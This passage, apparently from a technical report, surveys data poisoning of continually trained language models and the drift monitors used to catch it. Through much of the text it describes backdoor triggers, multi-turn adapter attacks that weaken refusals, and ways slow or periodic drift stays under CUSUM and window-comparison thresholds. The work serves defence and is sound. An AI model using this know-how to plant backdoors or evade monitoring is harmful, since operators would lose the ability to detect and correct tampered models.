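In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text collected mostly from the web. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean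 text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to stop refusing requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

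One of their smaller tests bears directly on slow attacks. When poisoned examples made up a large part of each training batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. The researchers suspect that the model has to train on poison in a certain number of separate steps, so putting many examples in one step wastes some of them. If so, an attacker loses nothing by spreading the poison thinly. Further training on clean data may still help the defender, because it slowly weakened the backdoor.

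In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found instead that the share of poisoned answers, rather than their number, determined how well the attack worked. They fine-tuned models on short, ordinary-looking answers that carried a hidden liking for something, such as Catholicism. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, both 40% poisoned.

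The local poison share probably explains the disagreement. No honest user votes on wags, and no clean document contains the trigger phrase, so the attacker's local share stays close to 100% however much clean data the operator adds on other subjects. Hillel and colleagues argue similarly that hostile votes all push the model the same way, while honest votes on other subjects push in directions unrelated to the false claim. In Draganov and colleagues' experiment, the clean and poisoned answers responded to the same kind of everyday request, so the clean ones could pull the model back.

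On a topic that users rarely discuss, a few accounts may be enough to poison the model. Someone with 20 accounts who votes ten times from each between updates supplies 200 votes, as many as the main voting experiment used. Honest users' votes should offer some protection on topics they rate every day, but the voting experiments didn't measure how much.

### Learning from the requests themselves

A service can also train on what people type, without any votes. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* tests this with an adapter, a small set of added parameters that lasts for one session. The attack can't reach other users, but the experiment is still valuable because the researchers ran each hostile conversation both with and without updates, which separates the effect of learning from that of a persuasive conversation.

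The researchers wrote 100 sequences of twelve requests. Each began with a harmless request and moved in small steps to one the model should refuse. Four models with roughly four to eight billion parameters answered all of them. In one version of each session, the service updated the adapter after each of the first eleven requests, while in the other the parameters never changed. Another language model judged whether the final answer complied with the request, and it agreed with human labels on 96% of 200 responses.

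Updates raised the attack success rate by an average of 13 percentage points under greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next word fragment. The increase was 22 points when the researchers drew ten random answers and counted the attack as successful if any complied. The more resistant models also became easier to attack. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate over ten answers rose from 20% to 51%.

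The attack rests on an approximation. If $\Delta\phi_t$ is the change to the adapter after request $t$, the log-probability of a response $y$ to the final request changes by about

$$\sum_{t=1}^{11} \Delta\phi_t\cdot\nabla_\phi \log p(y).$$

Each term is a dot product, like the one in the attack by Pang and colleagues. Small terms can still add up if they share a sign. Updates on harmful text about the same subject should give positive terms, and updates on other text should contribute little.

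The researchers checked this prediction with a control in which the model answered the hostile requests as before, but the service trained the adapter on replacement text. When that text was harmless and on the same topic, the average success rate was half a point lower than with no updates under greedy decoding, and a quarter of a point lower over ten answers. The attack still gained only on Llama, by 8 and 10 points respectively. Harmful text on a different topic raised the average success rate by a quarter of a point under greedy decoding and by 4.5 points over ten answers. The attack needed text that was both harmful and on topic. Two other styles of attack, which keep every request before the last free of harmful content, gained nothing consistent from the updates.

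The change was also narrow. When Qwen3-8B received the final request with no conversation before it, the adapter trained with eleven updates raised greedy compliance from 1% to 8%. Compliance was only 2.1% on the final requests of the other 99 sequences, so the updates had mostly weakened the model's resistance to one particular request.

Screening the requests worked well in this setting. Qwen3Guard, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, classified each request separately and flagged all 100 sequences before the final turn. The first flag came at request 6.6 on average, so a service that updates after each request would already have trained on five or six of them, but it could then discard the adapter.

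The researchers do not report a false alarm rate for this screen. They collected 400 harmless conversations but used them only to test a different detector, based on perplexity. The rate matters a great deal to an operator because if the screen wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, independently of each other, it would stop about 10% of harmless conversations within eleven requests. A content screen also looks for requests that a safety policy forbids, so it isn't designed to flag someone who prefers an insecure default or asks about wags.

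### Learning facts from what users say

Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, studied models that learn facts from their users' claims. The assistant of a university or a public office might do this to keep up with changing rules. They built an artificial stream in which they knew the status of every claim. When 30% of the new facts and lies were lies, it contained the following:

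| Kind of claim | Number | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| True facts about invented people, such as a birthplace or profession | 400 | Learn them |
| Lies about invented people | about 86 | Reject them |
| Lies about real facts that the model knows | about 86 | Reject them |
| Legitimate updates: real facts that have changed in the world of the experiment (some tests only) | 100 | Learn them |

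Each claim appeared twice, in shuffled order. The models read the stream in chunks of 16 claims and could update an adapter after each chunk, or about 70 to 100 times for most streams. The adapter persisted throughout. The researchers kept another 400 known facts out of the stream to measure forgetting. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B as the main model and repeated the key tests on two models with three billion parameters.

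Some recent methods for continual learning save effort by training only on surprising inputs. For a claim whose answer $y$ has $n$ word fragments after a prompt $x$, surprise is

$$s = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The learner here trained only on claims with $s$ above 1, which means that the model gave the answer's tokens a geometric mean probability below about 37%. This rule sensibly skips facts the model has already learned, but it nearly always admits lies about those facts, because the model gives such lies a low probability.

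Learners that selected surprising claims absorbed 84% to 93% of all the lies, including 99% to 100% of those about known facts and 68% to 86% of those about invented people. Metales and Grabenheinrich compared this with a learner that picked the same number of claims at random. It absorbed 89% of the lies about known facts, while the surprise-driven learner absorbed 99.5% in the same test. About a quarter of the claims each learner trained on were lies, the same proportion as in the stream. Selecting by surprise somewhat increased the damage, but most of the damage came from training on unchecked claims.

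These lies also appeared in open-ended answers. The surprise-driven learner reproduced 98% of the lies about known facts when the questions kept their original wording. When the questions were reworded, no learner in the test reproduced more than 37%. Much of what the models learned was therefore tied to a particular phrasing.

Hundreds of votes didn't get Zephyr to describe a wag in its own words, whereas two appearances of a lie were often enough in the claims experiment. The comparison is loose because the models differ in size and training settings. But the claims experiment trains the model directly to produce the false statement, while votes only raise the probability of something the model has already written. The learner also kept replaying the most surprising claims it had accepted, which probably gave it extra chances to learn lies about known facts. An operator who trains on users'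 statements as facts should assume much greater exposure than one who trains on their votes.

Checking each claim before the model learns from it helps only to the extent that the checker is accurate. With simulated judges of varying accuracy, the share of lies the model absorbed tracked the share the judge approved almost exactly. Real judges were cautious. Microsoft's phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, accepted 5.9% of the lies about known facts and 0.5% of those about invented people. It also rejected every true new fact that came without a source, and such facts are most of what an operator would hope to learn from users.

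### How ordinary the data can look

In the control in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, harmless text on the right topic had almost no effect. This is only partly reassuring, because nobody had searched for harmless text that would have an effect, and research on subliminal learning suggests that such text exists.

Cloud and colleagues first reported subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love some animal and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the teacher's. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student whose teacher loved owls mentioned owls even in answers to everyday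 questions. In the original experiment, the teacher and student start from the same base model, and the effect nearly vanished when Cloud and colleagues used different base models.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. With the best adapter size, a Qwen student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 20% or fewer when it didn't.

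An operator's own training loop may create these conditions unintentionally. A model that trains on ratings of its own answers has the same base model as the source of the data, and a deployed assistant may well see the same system prompt in training and in use. Training all the parameters instead of an adapter might remove the risk, but Nief and colleagues could not check this for the OpenAI models in the original study because the company doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. Draganov and colleagues also passed a hidden preference between model families using ordinary instructions and answers instead of numbers, though the strength of the effect varied a lot. After training on one set of answers written by Gemma 3, Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan as a favourite in 96% of tests, while Gemma 4 did so in 6%.

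Selecting existing data can be enough to change a model's behaviour. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) observe that almost any training example correlates slightly, positively or negatively, with a behaviour it never mentions. When they selected preference pairs that correlated positively with a chosen behaviour, the small effects added up. A model trained on a selection with no Spanish began to answer in Spanish. The effects carried over to other model families. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers used this method to choose 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs in a public dataset. Training on them made several models more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on a random selection did.

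A patient attacker can rate ordinary answers to influence which ones the model imitates, without any single vote rewarding something false. These votes could matter over time. In an invented example, the effect of an honest record on some behaviour averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that of a hostile record averages 0.2, far too little to notice in a single record. In a round with 100,000 honest and 1,000 hostile records, the honest total varies by chance by about plus or minus 316, which hides the attacker's 200. After 25 rounds, the chance variation is about 1,600, while the attacker has contributed 5,000. The example leaves out any tendency of honest data to pull the model back, which would limit the drift as it does for a moving average.

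People are also poor at spotting such data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search that found 6,575 training sets of about 150 examples each that read like normal data but change some unrelated behaviour. One consists of everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. The search used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 72% of the sets had their effect on all five other models tested.

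Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the sets and pick, from eight behaviours, one that each set would cause. The participants were right 63% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 86% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many sets cause several of the eight behaviours. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counted as correct, the participants scored 21% and the model 57%, against 12.5% for guessing.

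Such surprises also happen in production without an attacker. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's discovery, only after release, that a dataset of business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

These results do not show that an ordinary user can do the same. The effects Ye and colleagues found were often modest, and some did not reappear when they trained the model again. More importantly, they controlled the entire training set, as did the researchers who selected preference pairs, while a user's contributions are mixed with everyone else's. Draganov and colleagues tested dilution and found that their attack weakened as the share of poisoned data fell. The safest reading is that harmless-looking data are usually harmless, but that a careful attacker may find exceptions that a reviewer would miss.

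### Many updates or a single round

Slow-drift poisoning takes place over many updates, and most of this evidence doesn't.

| Experiment | Hostile data | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Hillel and colleagues | 200 of 2,000 votes in the main test | One round |
| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents in pretraining | One long run with poison spread through it |
| *Adaptation or Poisoning?* | Eleven requests | Eleven updates, then the service discards the adapter |
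| Metales and Grabenheinrich | 30% lies in most tests | Roughly 70 to 100 updates that persist |
| Aden-Ali and colleagues | A whole set of selected pairs | One round |
| Ye and colleagues | A whole set of about 150 examples | One round |

Only the claims experiment has an attacker who contributes to dozens of lasting updates. But nearly a third of that stream is lies, far more than most users could supply, and each lie is obviously false. The researchers also fixed the lies in advance, so for the most part their attacker didn't respond to what the model had learned. None of these experiments tests the case an operator most needs to know about, a small group of people who vote for weeks and adjust to each new checkpoint.

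Operators can fill part of this gap by using test accounts on a private copy of the training loop to vote for a harmless invented fact and for one of two equally good coding styles. A few hundred votes per round would be a reasonable start. They should then ask each checkpoint open questions, since multiple-choice tests exaggerate the effect, and keep asking after the votes stop to see how long the change lasts.

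## Monitoring the incoming data for change

Distribution monitoring tests whether new telemetry differs from old, so an operator can look for poison before training on the new data. The tests take little compute, and engineers have used some of them to monitor factory production since the 1950s. But engineers designed most of these tests to catch faults and benign changes, and a patient attacker can stay below their thresholds.

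### What an operator can watch

Inputs are the easiest data to monitor because they need no labels. An operator can count the requests about each library, track their length, or convert each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. An attacker who floods a small topic raises the number of requests about it, but one who sends ordinary requests and only votes dishonestly may barely change the inputs.

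A voting attack is more likely to show up in the ratings, such as the acceptance rate for a suggestion or the share of thumbs-up votes on a topic. The operator should compute these separately for each topic, as with the local poison share.

The model's error rate is the most informative signal if the operator knows the right answers. But those answers often come from users. If the operator counts a rejected suggestion as an error, an attacker who accepts a bad suggestion makes the model look more accurate. A monitor that alerts only when the error rate rises will miss this attack.

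Disagreement between two models can partly substitute for the error rate. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, one model made the predictions and a second was used for detection. Their disagreement jumped when an attack began, much as the error rate did, and tracking it took fewer labels. But that attack started abruptly. A gradual attack need not cause a jump, and two models that both retrain on poisoned telemetry may drift together.

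### Comparing two windows of data

The simplest approach takes a window of old records and a window of new ones and asks whether both could have come from the same distribution. For a single number, such as the length of a request, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It computes

$$D = \max_x |F_{\text{old}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x)|,$$

where $F(x)$ is the fraction of records in a window with a value of at most $x$. With 100 records in each window, $D$ has to exceed about 0.19 to keep the false alarm rate at 5%. With 10,000 in each, 0.019 is enough. Large topics therefore allow much finer tests, but they also produce alarms about honest changes too small to matter.

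Operators often run this test on one feature at a time, so it cannot detect changes in the relationship between features. Suppose half of a model's suggestions use a secure setting and half an insecure one, and users accept 20% of each. If acceptance of the insecure ones rises to 26% while acceptance of the secure ones falls to 14%, the overall acceptance rate is still 20%. The mix of suggestions is also unchanged, so separate tests on acceptance and setting would find nothing.

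A test on all features together can catch this. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses a function $k(x,y)$ that measures the similarity of two records:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ come from the old window, and $y$ and $y'$ from the new one. If the windows have the same distribution, records are as similar across windows as within them, so the result is close to zero. To set the threshold, the operator can shuffle the records between the windows many times and see how large the MMD gets by chance.

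An attacker who knows the test can work around it. For example, *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) describes an attack that alters malware to evade a classifier while trying to keep the MMD, among other quantities, small.

### Tracking an error rate

Other detectors track a running error rate. The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, records the error rate $p_i$ after $i$ predictions and its standard deviation, $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$. It stores $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$, the values of $p_i$ and $s_i$ when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when $p_i + s_i$ exceeds $p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$ and an alarm when it exceeds $p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$.

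Because $p_i$ averages the whole history, DDM takes longer to detect a change the longer the error rate has been stable. If a model has a 10% error rate over 100,000 predictions and the rate then rises to 12%, DDM raises an alarm after roughly 10,500 more predictions. After a million predictions at 10%, it would take about 31,000. Korycki and Krawczyk list several variants that reduce this problem. One discards old records, and another tracks the distance between consecutive errors, which makes it more responsive to gradual change.

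ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent data that grows while the data look stable. It repeatedly splits the window into an older and a newer part, and raises an alarm when their averages differ by more than a threshold. It then drops the older part. Because the window can become long, ADWIN may eventually detect quite a slow drift, but after the alarm the shifted data become the baseline.

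The response to an alarm matters even more. Researchers usually pair these detectors with models that are meant to adapt to change. Korycki and Krawczyk explain that a warning makes the system start saving recent records, and an alarm makes it replace the old model with one trained on them. If the change is an attack, replacing the model speeds the attack up. An operator worried about poisoning should send the alarm to a person instead of the training pipeline.

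### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up deviations that are individually too small to notice but mostly point the same way. Let $z_t$ be the latest measurement minus its normal mean, divided by its normal standard deviation. Then

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k),$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds $h$. The allowance $k$ comes off at every step, so ordinary variation keeps pulling the sum back to zero. Starting from zero with $k = 0.5$, a measurement of 1.2 brings the sum to 0.7, a second one of 0.1 lowers it to 0.3, and a third of −0.4 resets it to zero. A second sum with the signs reversed catches downward shifts.

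SAS, a maker of statistical software, publishes tables of the average number of measurements before an alarm. The times in the last column assume one measurement per five-hour update, as in Cursor's loop for Composer.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Measurements until alarm, $k=0.25$, $h=8$ | Measurements until alarm, $k=0.5$, $h=5$ | Time for $k=0.5$, $h=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 737 | 931 | 194 days |
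| 0.25 | 84 | 142 | 30 days |
| 0.5 | 29 | 38 | 8 days |
| 0.75 | 16 | 17 | 3.6 days |
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 2.2 days |
| 2 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 20 hours |

Halving the shift from 1 to 0.5 makes the wait nearly four times as long, and so does halving it again. This is because the sum changes by the shift minus $k$ in an average step. A shift of 1 raises the sum by 0.5 per step on average, but at a shift of 0.25 the sum tends to fall and crosses the threshold only after a run of chance deviations.

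Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the usual rule of setting $k$ to half the shift one wants to catch. Among monitors with the same false alarm rate, that choice catches a shift of this size fastest. The default of 0.5 therefore suits a shift of one standard deviation, which is large for a slow attack. Lowering $k$ to 0.25 and raising $h$ to 8 cuts the time to detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation from 142 measurements to 84, but makes false alarms somewhat more frequent and the response to big shifts slightly slower.

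Even with the default settings, the cumulative sum detects small shifts much sooner than the older kind of chart, which judges each measurement by itself. In a comparison on the user site of JMP, another statistics package, the older chart took 155 measurements on average to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, and the cumulative sum took 38.

Suppose users accept a suggestion 20% of the time, and an attacker pushes the recorded rate to 25%. If the suggestion is shown 64 times per update, the rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The attacker's shift is then one standard deviation, and the alarm comes after about ten updates, or two days. With 16 showings per update, the standard deviation is 10 points and the alarm takes about eight days, which is still fast compared with an attack that lasts for months.

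The published delays assume independent, normally distributed measurements with a known mean, but real acceptance rates have weekly cycles and good and bad spells, which cause extra false alarms. More monitors also produce more false alarms. An operator who watches 10,000 topics with $k=0.5$ and $h=5$ should expect about 11 false alarms per update, or more than 50 a day. Raising $h$ to 6 reduces that to about 19 a day but increases the delay in detecting a shift of half a standard deviation from 38 measurements to 51.

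### Choosing a baseline

All of these tests compare the new data with a baseline, and for slow attacks the choice of baseline matters more than the choice of test.

Suppose a topic's daily acceptance rate has a standard deviation of 1 in suitable units, and an attacker moves it by 0.02 a day. The drift then changes the weekly average by only 0.14 from one week to the next, while chance alone gives that difference a standard deviation of 0.53. A test that compares adjacent weeks with a 5% false alarm rate would flag this drift 5.8% of the time, so it is nearly useless. After 100 days the rate has moved by 2, and the same test would flag the drift about 96% of the time if it compared the latest week with a fixed reference week.

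The sliding baseline fails because each week's poisoned data become the standard for the next week. A cumulative sum doesn't help if its mean slides too, because today's rate is only 0.08 standard deviations above the average of the previous seven days, far below an allowance of 0.5. With a fixed mean, the drift exceeds the allowance from day 26 and the sum passes 5 on day 47, when the rate has moved by almost one standard deviation. These dates ignore chance variation, which would usually trigger the alarm earlier. A test designed for a steady trend may detect the drift even sooner. *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* reports that such a test had the best overall performance on gradual drifts when false alarms were rare.

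A sliding baseline can reveal the attack in the first few days if the attacker starts at full strength. In the earlier example of a model that tracks an average, an attacker with a 5% share placed every poisoned record three standard deviations out. The model took weeks to reach its limit, but the average of the incoming data jumped by 0.15 standard deviations on the first day. In a topic with 1,000 records a day, that is almost five times the chance variation in the daily average. After the first few days, both windows contain the poison and the difference disappears. An attacker who builds up the share over several weeks avoids the jump.

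A fixed baseline also raises alarms on legitimate drift. If honest users' tastes move by 0.02 a day, the alarm comes on the same day as it would for an attacker who shifts the data at that rate. The operator then has to move the baseline or accept a permanent alarm. An operator who moves it after every alarm without finding a cause has in effect built a slow sliding baseline, and a patient attacker can wait for each move.

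A reasonable compromise is to compare incoming data with both a sliding baseline, which catches sudden changes, and a fixed one, which catches slow changes and is updated only after somebody has explained the difference. Comparing each topic with similar topics also helps, because it filters out changes that affect all of them. For example, a new editor layout may raise acceptance rates in every topic, while a targeted attack raises them in one. This comparison doesn't filter out legitimate changes within a single topic, such as a new version of a library.

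The reference also needs to be long. With the numbers above, the average of a single week is typically off by about 0.4 standard deviations. The table shows that even an error of 0.25 in the unlucky direction makes false alarms come after 142 measurements instead of 931. A reference of 100 days reduces the typical error to 0.1, provided those days were clean.

### Drifts that cancel out within a window

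A steady creep escapes a sliding window because the data are noisy. Some drifts would escape even with unlimited data. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out which ones. They let the data at time $t$ come from a mixture,

$$\mathcal{D}_t = f(t)\,P + (1-f(t))\,Q,$$

of two distributions $P$ and $Q$. A detector that compares two windows looks only at the average mixture in each, so it misses any drift for which $f$ has the same average in every pair of windows it compares.

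Comparing two adjacent sliding windows of length $l$ misses the drifts that repeat with period $l$. A fixed reference window also misses repeating drifts if their average matches that of the reference period. A reference window that keeps growing misses only drifts that end before monitoring starts. These results hold for any measure of distance between the windows, so switching to another two-sample test doesn't help detect these drifts.

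Hinder and colleagues tested the theory on artificial streams of 1,000 records, using an MMD test and a sliding window of 100 records. In 500 runs, comparing two sliding windows almost never produced a convincing alarm for a drift that repeated every 100 records. The smallest p-value in a stream was usually between 0.27 and 0.39. Using a growing reference instead detected the same drift practically every time. The theory's predictions failed in only one of the 25 combinations of drift and window tested.

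A comparison of consecutive weeks would therefore miss an attacker who sends poison every Monday, once the pattern was established. Adding a second monitor with a different window length closes most of this gap, because both monitors would have to miss the drift. The slow creep in the earlier example is a different kind of drift, and Hinder and colleagues warn that their constructed drifts may be numerically unstable. The result is therefore more useful for checking a monitoring setup than for predicting what attackers will do.

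An operator can use the same mathematics to ignore harmless cycles. Hinder and colleagues monitored pressure in a water network to find a leak. Their detector flagged weekends when it used one-day windows, but mainly flagged the leak when it used one-week windows, because the weekly cycle cancelled out. Data from coding assistants presumably has a weekly cycle too, so windows of whole weeks are a sensible default.

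### A detector meant to ignore poison

An ideal monitor would raise an alarm for real drift and ignore drift caused by poisoning. Korycki and Krawczyk tried to build one. Their detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that, like the autoencoders mentioned earlier, reconstructs records less well when the data change. The detector fits a trend to the reconstruction error over recent batches and tests whether the trend in one batch helps predict the trend in the next. If it doesn't, the detector signals drift.

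Two additions are supposed to keep poison from influencing the network. One limits the effect of extreme records on each update. The other models corrupted inputs as random noise and switches off inputs that seem corrupted.

They tested the detector on 12 data streams and compared it with five older ones. In one experiment they randomly mislabeled 5% to 25% of the records. In another they inserted 10 to 100 artificial clusters of 250 records each. They judged each detector by the accuracy of a classifier that adapted whenever the detector signaled a change. Even with 25% of the records mislabeled, accuracy with the new detector did not drop sharply on any stream, while with the older detectors it often fell close to the level of random guessing.

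These results are good against the poison they used, but slow-drift poisoning is different. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that valid drift becomes more present as the stream continues, while attacks may come periodically and usually make up only a small part of the data. An attacker who sends a small, steadily growing number of records over several months fits their description of valid drift at least as well as real drift does. A determined attacker's votes also all push the same way, whereas randomly wrong labels partly cancel out. The assumption can also fail for legitimate changes, because a change in a niche library may stay small forever and a detector that ignores small changes would miss it.

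### Attacks aimed at the monitor

Some security systems score how unfamiliar each record is. This differs from screening requests for forbidden content, because an unfamiliar record may be harmless. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked two such detectors, CADE and Transcendent, each paired with a classifier that labelled software as malicious or harmless. A human analyst inspected the month's 500 most unfamiliar files, out of about 6,200 Windows programs in one dataset and 4,100 Android apps in the other. To succeed, malware had to fool the classifier and stay out of the 500 files the analyst inspected.

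The attacker knew a tenth of the training data and used it to build substitute models for preparing the attack. Against the classifier alone, larger changes to the malware worked better. On the Windows data, the success rate rose from 78% to 100% as the limit on the changes rose from 0.25 to 1, with each feature scaled from 0 to 1. When CADE was used alongside the classifier, success could fall as the changes grew, because CADE measures how far a file lies from the centre of each known class and heavily altered files ended up far from all of them.

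Poisoning the training data followed a similar pattern. The attacker added a trigger to harmless programs, which kept their correct labels, so that the retrained models would later accept malware with the same trigger. In most configurations, a hundred such files were enough to fool the classifier nearly every time. But adding more poisoned files could make the combined attack less successful. CADE's network has to tell the poisoned files apart to reconstruct them, and when there was no room left near the centre of the harmless class, it placed them further out. In one configuration, the average distance of the triggered malware from that centre grew from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000. With a larger network on the same data, the distance did not grow.

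Transcendent scores samples by their distance from the boundary between the classes, so strongly altered malware deep on the harmless side could count as typical. Transcendent was therefore more likely to miss the large changes that CADE flagged.

This kind of monitor is useful because it can discourage large or numerous changes, but it also gives the attacker a reason to be subtle. Yang and colleagues did not test an attack spread over many updates. Their detector also selected the most unfamiliar new files for the training set. Like the language model that learned only from surprising claims, such a system gives odd-looking data a better chance of influencing the model.

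### A cumulative sum against stealthy poison

The most direct test of a cumulative sum as a screen for training data comes from robotics. Hu, Sun and Zheng attacked world models, which predict the outcomes of a robot's actions, in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026). The operator fine-tuned a model on 5,000 recorded steps, and the attacker could falsify the outcome in up to 10% of them. The attack optimised the false outcomes to mislead the model, with a penalty that kept them about as far from the clean model's predictions as real outcomes are.

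The defender had a trusted reference model. The screen measured the distance between the recorded outcome and the reference model's prediction for each step, then ran a cumulative sum over the recording. Hu and colleagues used clean recordings to set the threshold to give a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Task and attack | Poisoned recordings flagged | Clean recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object, aggressive | 40% | 6% |
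| Pushing an object, stealthy | 8% | 6% |
| Walking, aggressive | 20% | 10% |
| Walking, stealthy | 10% | 10% |

In the pushing task, the screen caught four of the 50 stealthy recordings and wrongly flagged three of the 50 clean ones. The walking task had only ten of each, too few to measure a false alarm rate properly. Still, the screen clearly had little or no power to detect the stealthy attack, which nonetheless lowered the robot's score by 8% in the pushing task and 11% in the walking task.

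Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker stronger than an ordinary user, with access to the model's weights and the ability to alter stored records, for example through a compromised logging system. The screen was also weaker than it could have been, because it restarted with every recording and had at most 500 steps to add up. A sum over weeks of data could catch a smaller shift in the average distance, but this attack aimed to leave that average unchanged. The screen measured how wrong each outcome was but not in which direction, and the direction misled the model.

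Discarding unusual records did not work either. In one test on the walking task, the defender discarded the 20% of steps that deviated most from the reference model, and the robot's score fell from 521 to 183. A clean model scored about 866. Scores varied a lot between runs. Hu and colleagues suspect that the filter removed clean steps and so increased the attack's influence.

### What an alarm establishes

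An alarm is primarily evidence that the data changed. With thousands of monitors, some alarms will happen by chance, so the operator should reset the sum to zero, keep the same reference and wait for new data. An alarm caused by chance probably won't repeat soon, while a lasting shift will trigger another after roughly the delay in the table.

If each monitor tracks one statistic for one topic, the operator can tell from the alarm what changed. A joint test such as MMD gives a single number for all features, so the operator has to repeat the comparison on smaller groups of records to locate the change.

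The last time a cumulative sum was zero is an estimate of when the change began. For a slow drift, this estimate is late. In the example with a drift of 0.02 standard deviations a day, the attack started on day 1, but without chance variation the sum would stay at zero until day 25. An operator who wants a checkpoint from before the attack should go back considerably further than the estimate.

A popular tutorial and a group of hostile accounts can raise an acceptance rate in the same way, so the operator cannot identify the cause from the alarm alone. To tell them apart, the operator needs to know, for example, whether the extra acceptances came from thousands of unrelated users or from twenty accounts opened last month.

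## Tracing where the data came from

To trace a change in the data to the accounts behind it, an operator needs a provenance record for each item of telemetry. The operator has to create this record when the item arrives, because nobody can reconstruct most of it months later. With these records, the operator can test items as a group when each one looks harmless on its own.

### What to record

| What to record | What it is good for |
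|---|---|
| Account, and how strongly the operator has verified its owner | Finding everything one account contributed, and giving less trust to accounts that cost nothing to create |
| Channel, such as the editor or a programming interface | Separating clicks in the product from records that a script can send in bulk |
| Time of arrival | Spotting bursts, or votes that arrive at fixed intervals |
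| Checkpoint that produced the output | Telling whether the user reacted to the current model or an older one |
| Origin of any outside text, such as the address of a web page | Finding text that many users passed on from one place |
| Later edits, filters and labels | Reconstructing what the model actually trained on |
| Updates that used the item | Finding the checkpoints it may have influenced |

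Several of these fields come from Zhang and colleagues, who also recommend comparing the events that users' software reports with the events that reach the operator's analytics. A mismatch may mean somebody altered the data on the way. This check doesn't catch users who modify the software on their own computers to report acceptances that never happened.

### Protecting the record

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes a system that protects training data with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and changing a single character produces a completely different code. For a large dataset, the system computes a hash for each chunk, lists the hashes in a file called a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key. Before training, the operator recomputes the hashes and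 checks the signature with the matching public key. If somebody has altered a record, the hash of its chunk no longer matches the one in the manifest.

When someone transforms the data, the new version gets its own manifest, which links to the manifests of its source data. An investigator can follow these links from a finished model back to the original records. The system can also record manifests in a tamper-proof ledger that preserves their order. A signature alone is weaker evidence of timing because it relies on the signer's clock, which an attacker may have changed.

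All this protects records only after the operator has signed them. The operator receives and signs a hostile vote like any other.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends similar protections in *AI Data Security* (2025), which it wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operators should record each lasting change to the data in a signed, append-only ledger, and anyone who revises the data should sign the revision. Before every training run, operators should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the database. User feedback should meet the same security standards as other training data, and operators should revalidate the model whenever they add new feedback. On a five-hour cycle, they would do this about five times a day, so most of these checks have to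 run automatically.

The agencies' advice on telling poisoning from data drift is much less useful against slow-drift poisoning. They consider gradual changes more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic ones more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want a quick and significant effect. That may well be true of most attacks, but a slow-drift attacker deliberately makes changes gradually. An operator who used this rule to decide which alarms to investigate would therefore skip the ones caused by slow-drift poisoning.

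### Storage and privacy

The record takes little space. At 200 bytes per request, a record of Tab's 400 million requests a day would take 80 gigabytes a day, or about 29 terabytes a year. To retrain without a suspicious group, the operator also needs to keep the requests and answers. At 10 kilobytes per request and its answer, those would take about 1.5 petabytes a year.

Signing every record separately would be wasteful. The NSA recommends signatures that resist quantum computers, and each one takes at least 2,420 bytes under the ML-DSA standard, so signing every record would add almost a terabyte a day. Signing one manifest that covers millions of records adds practically no overhead.

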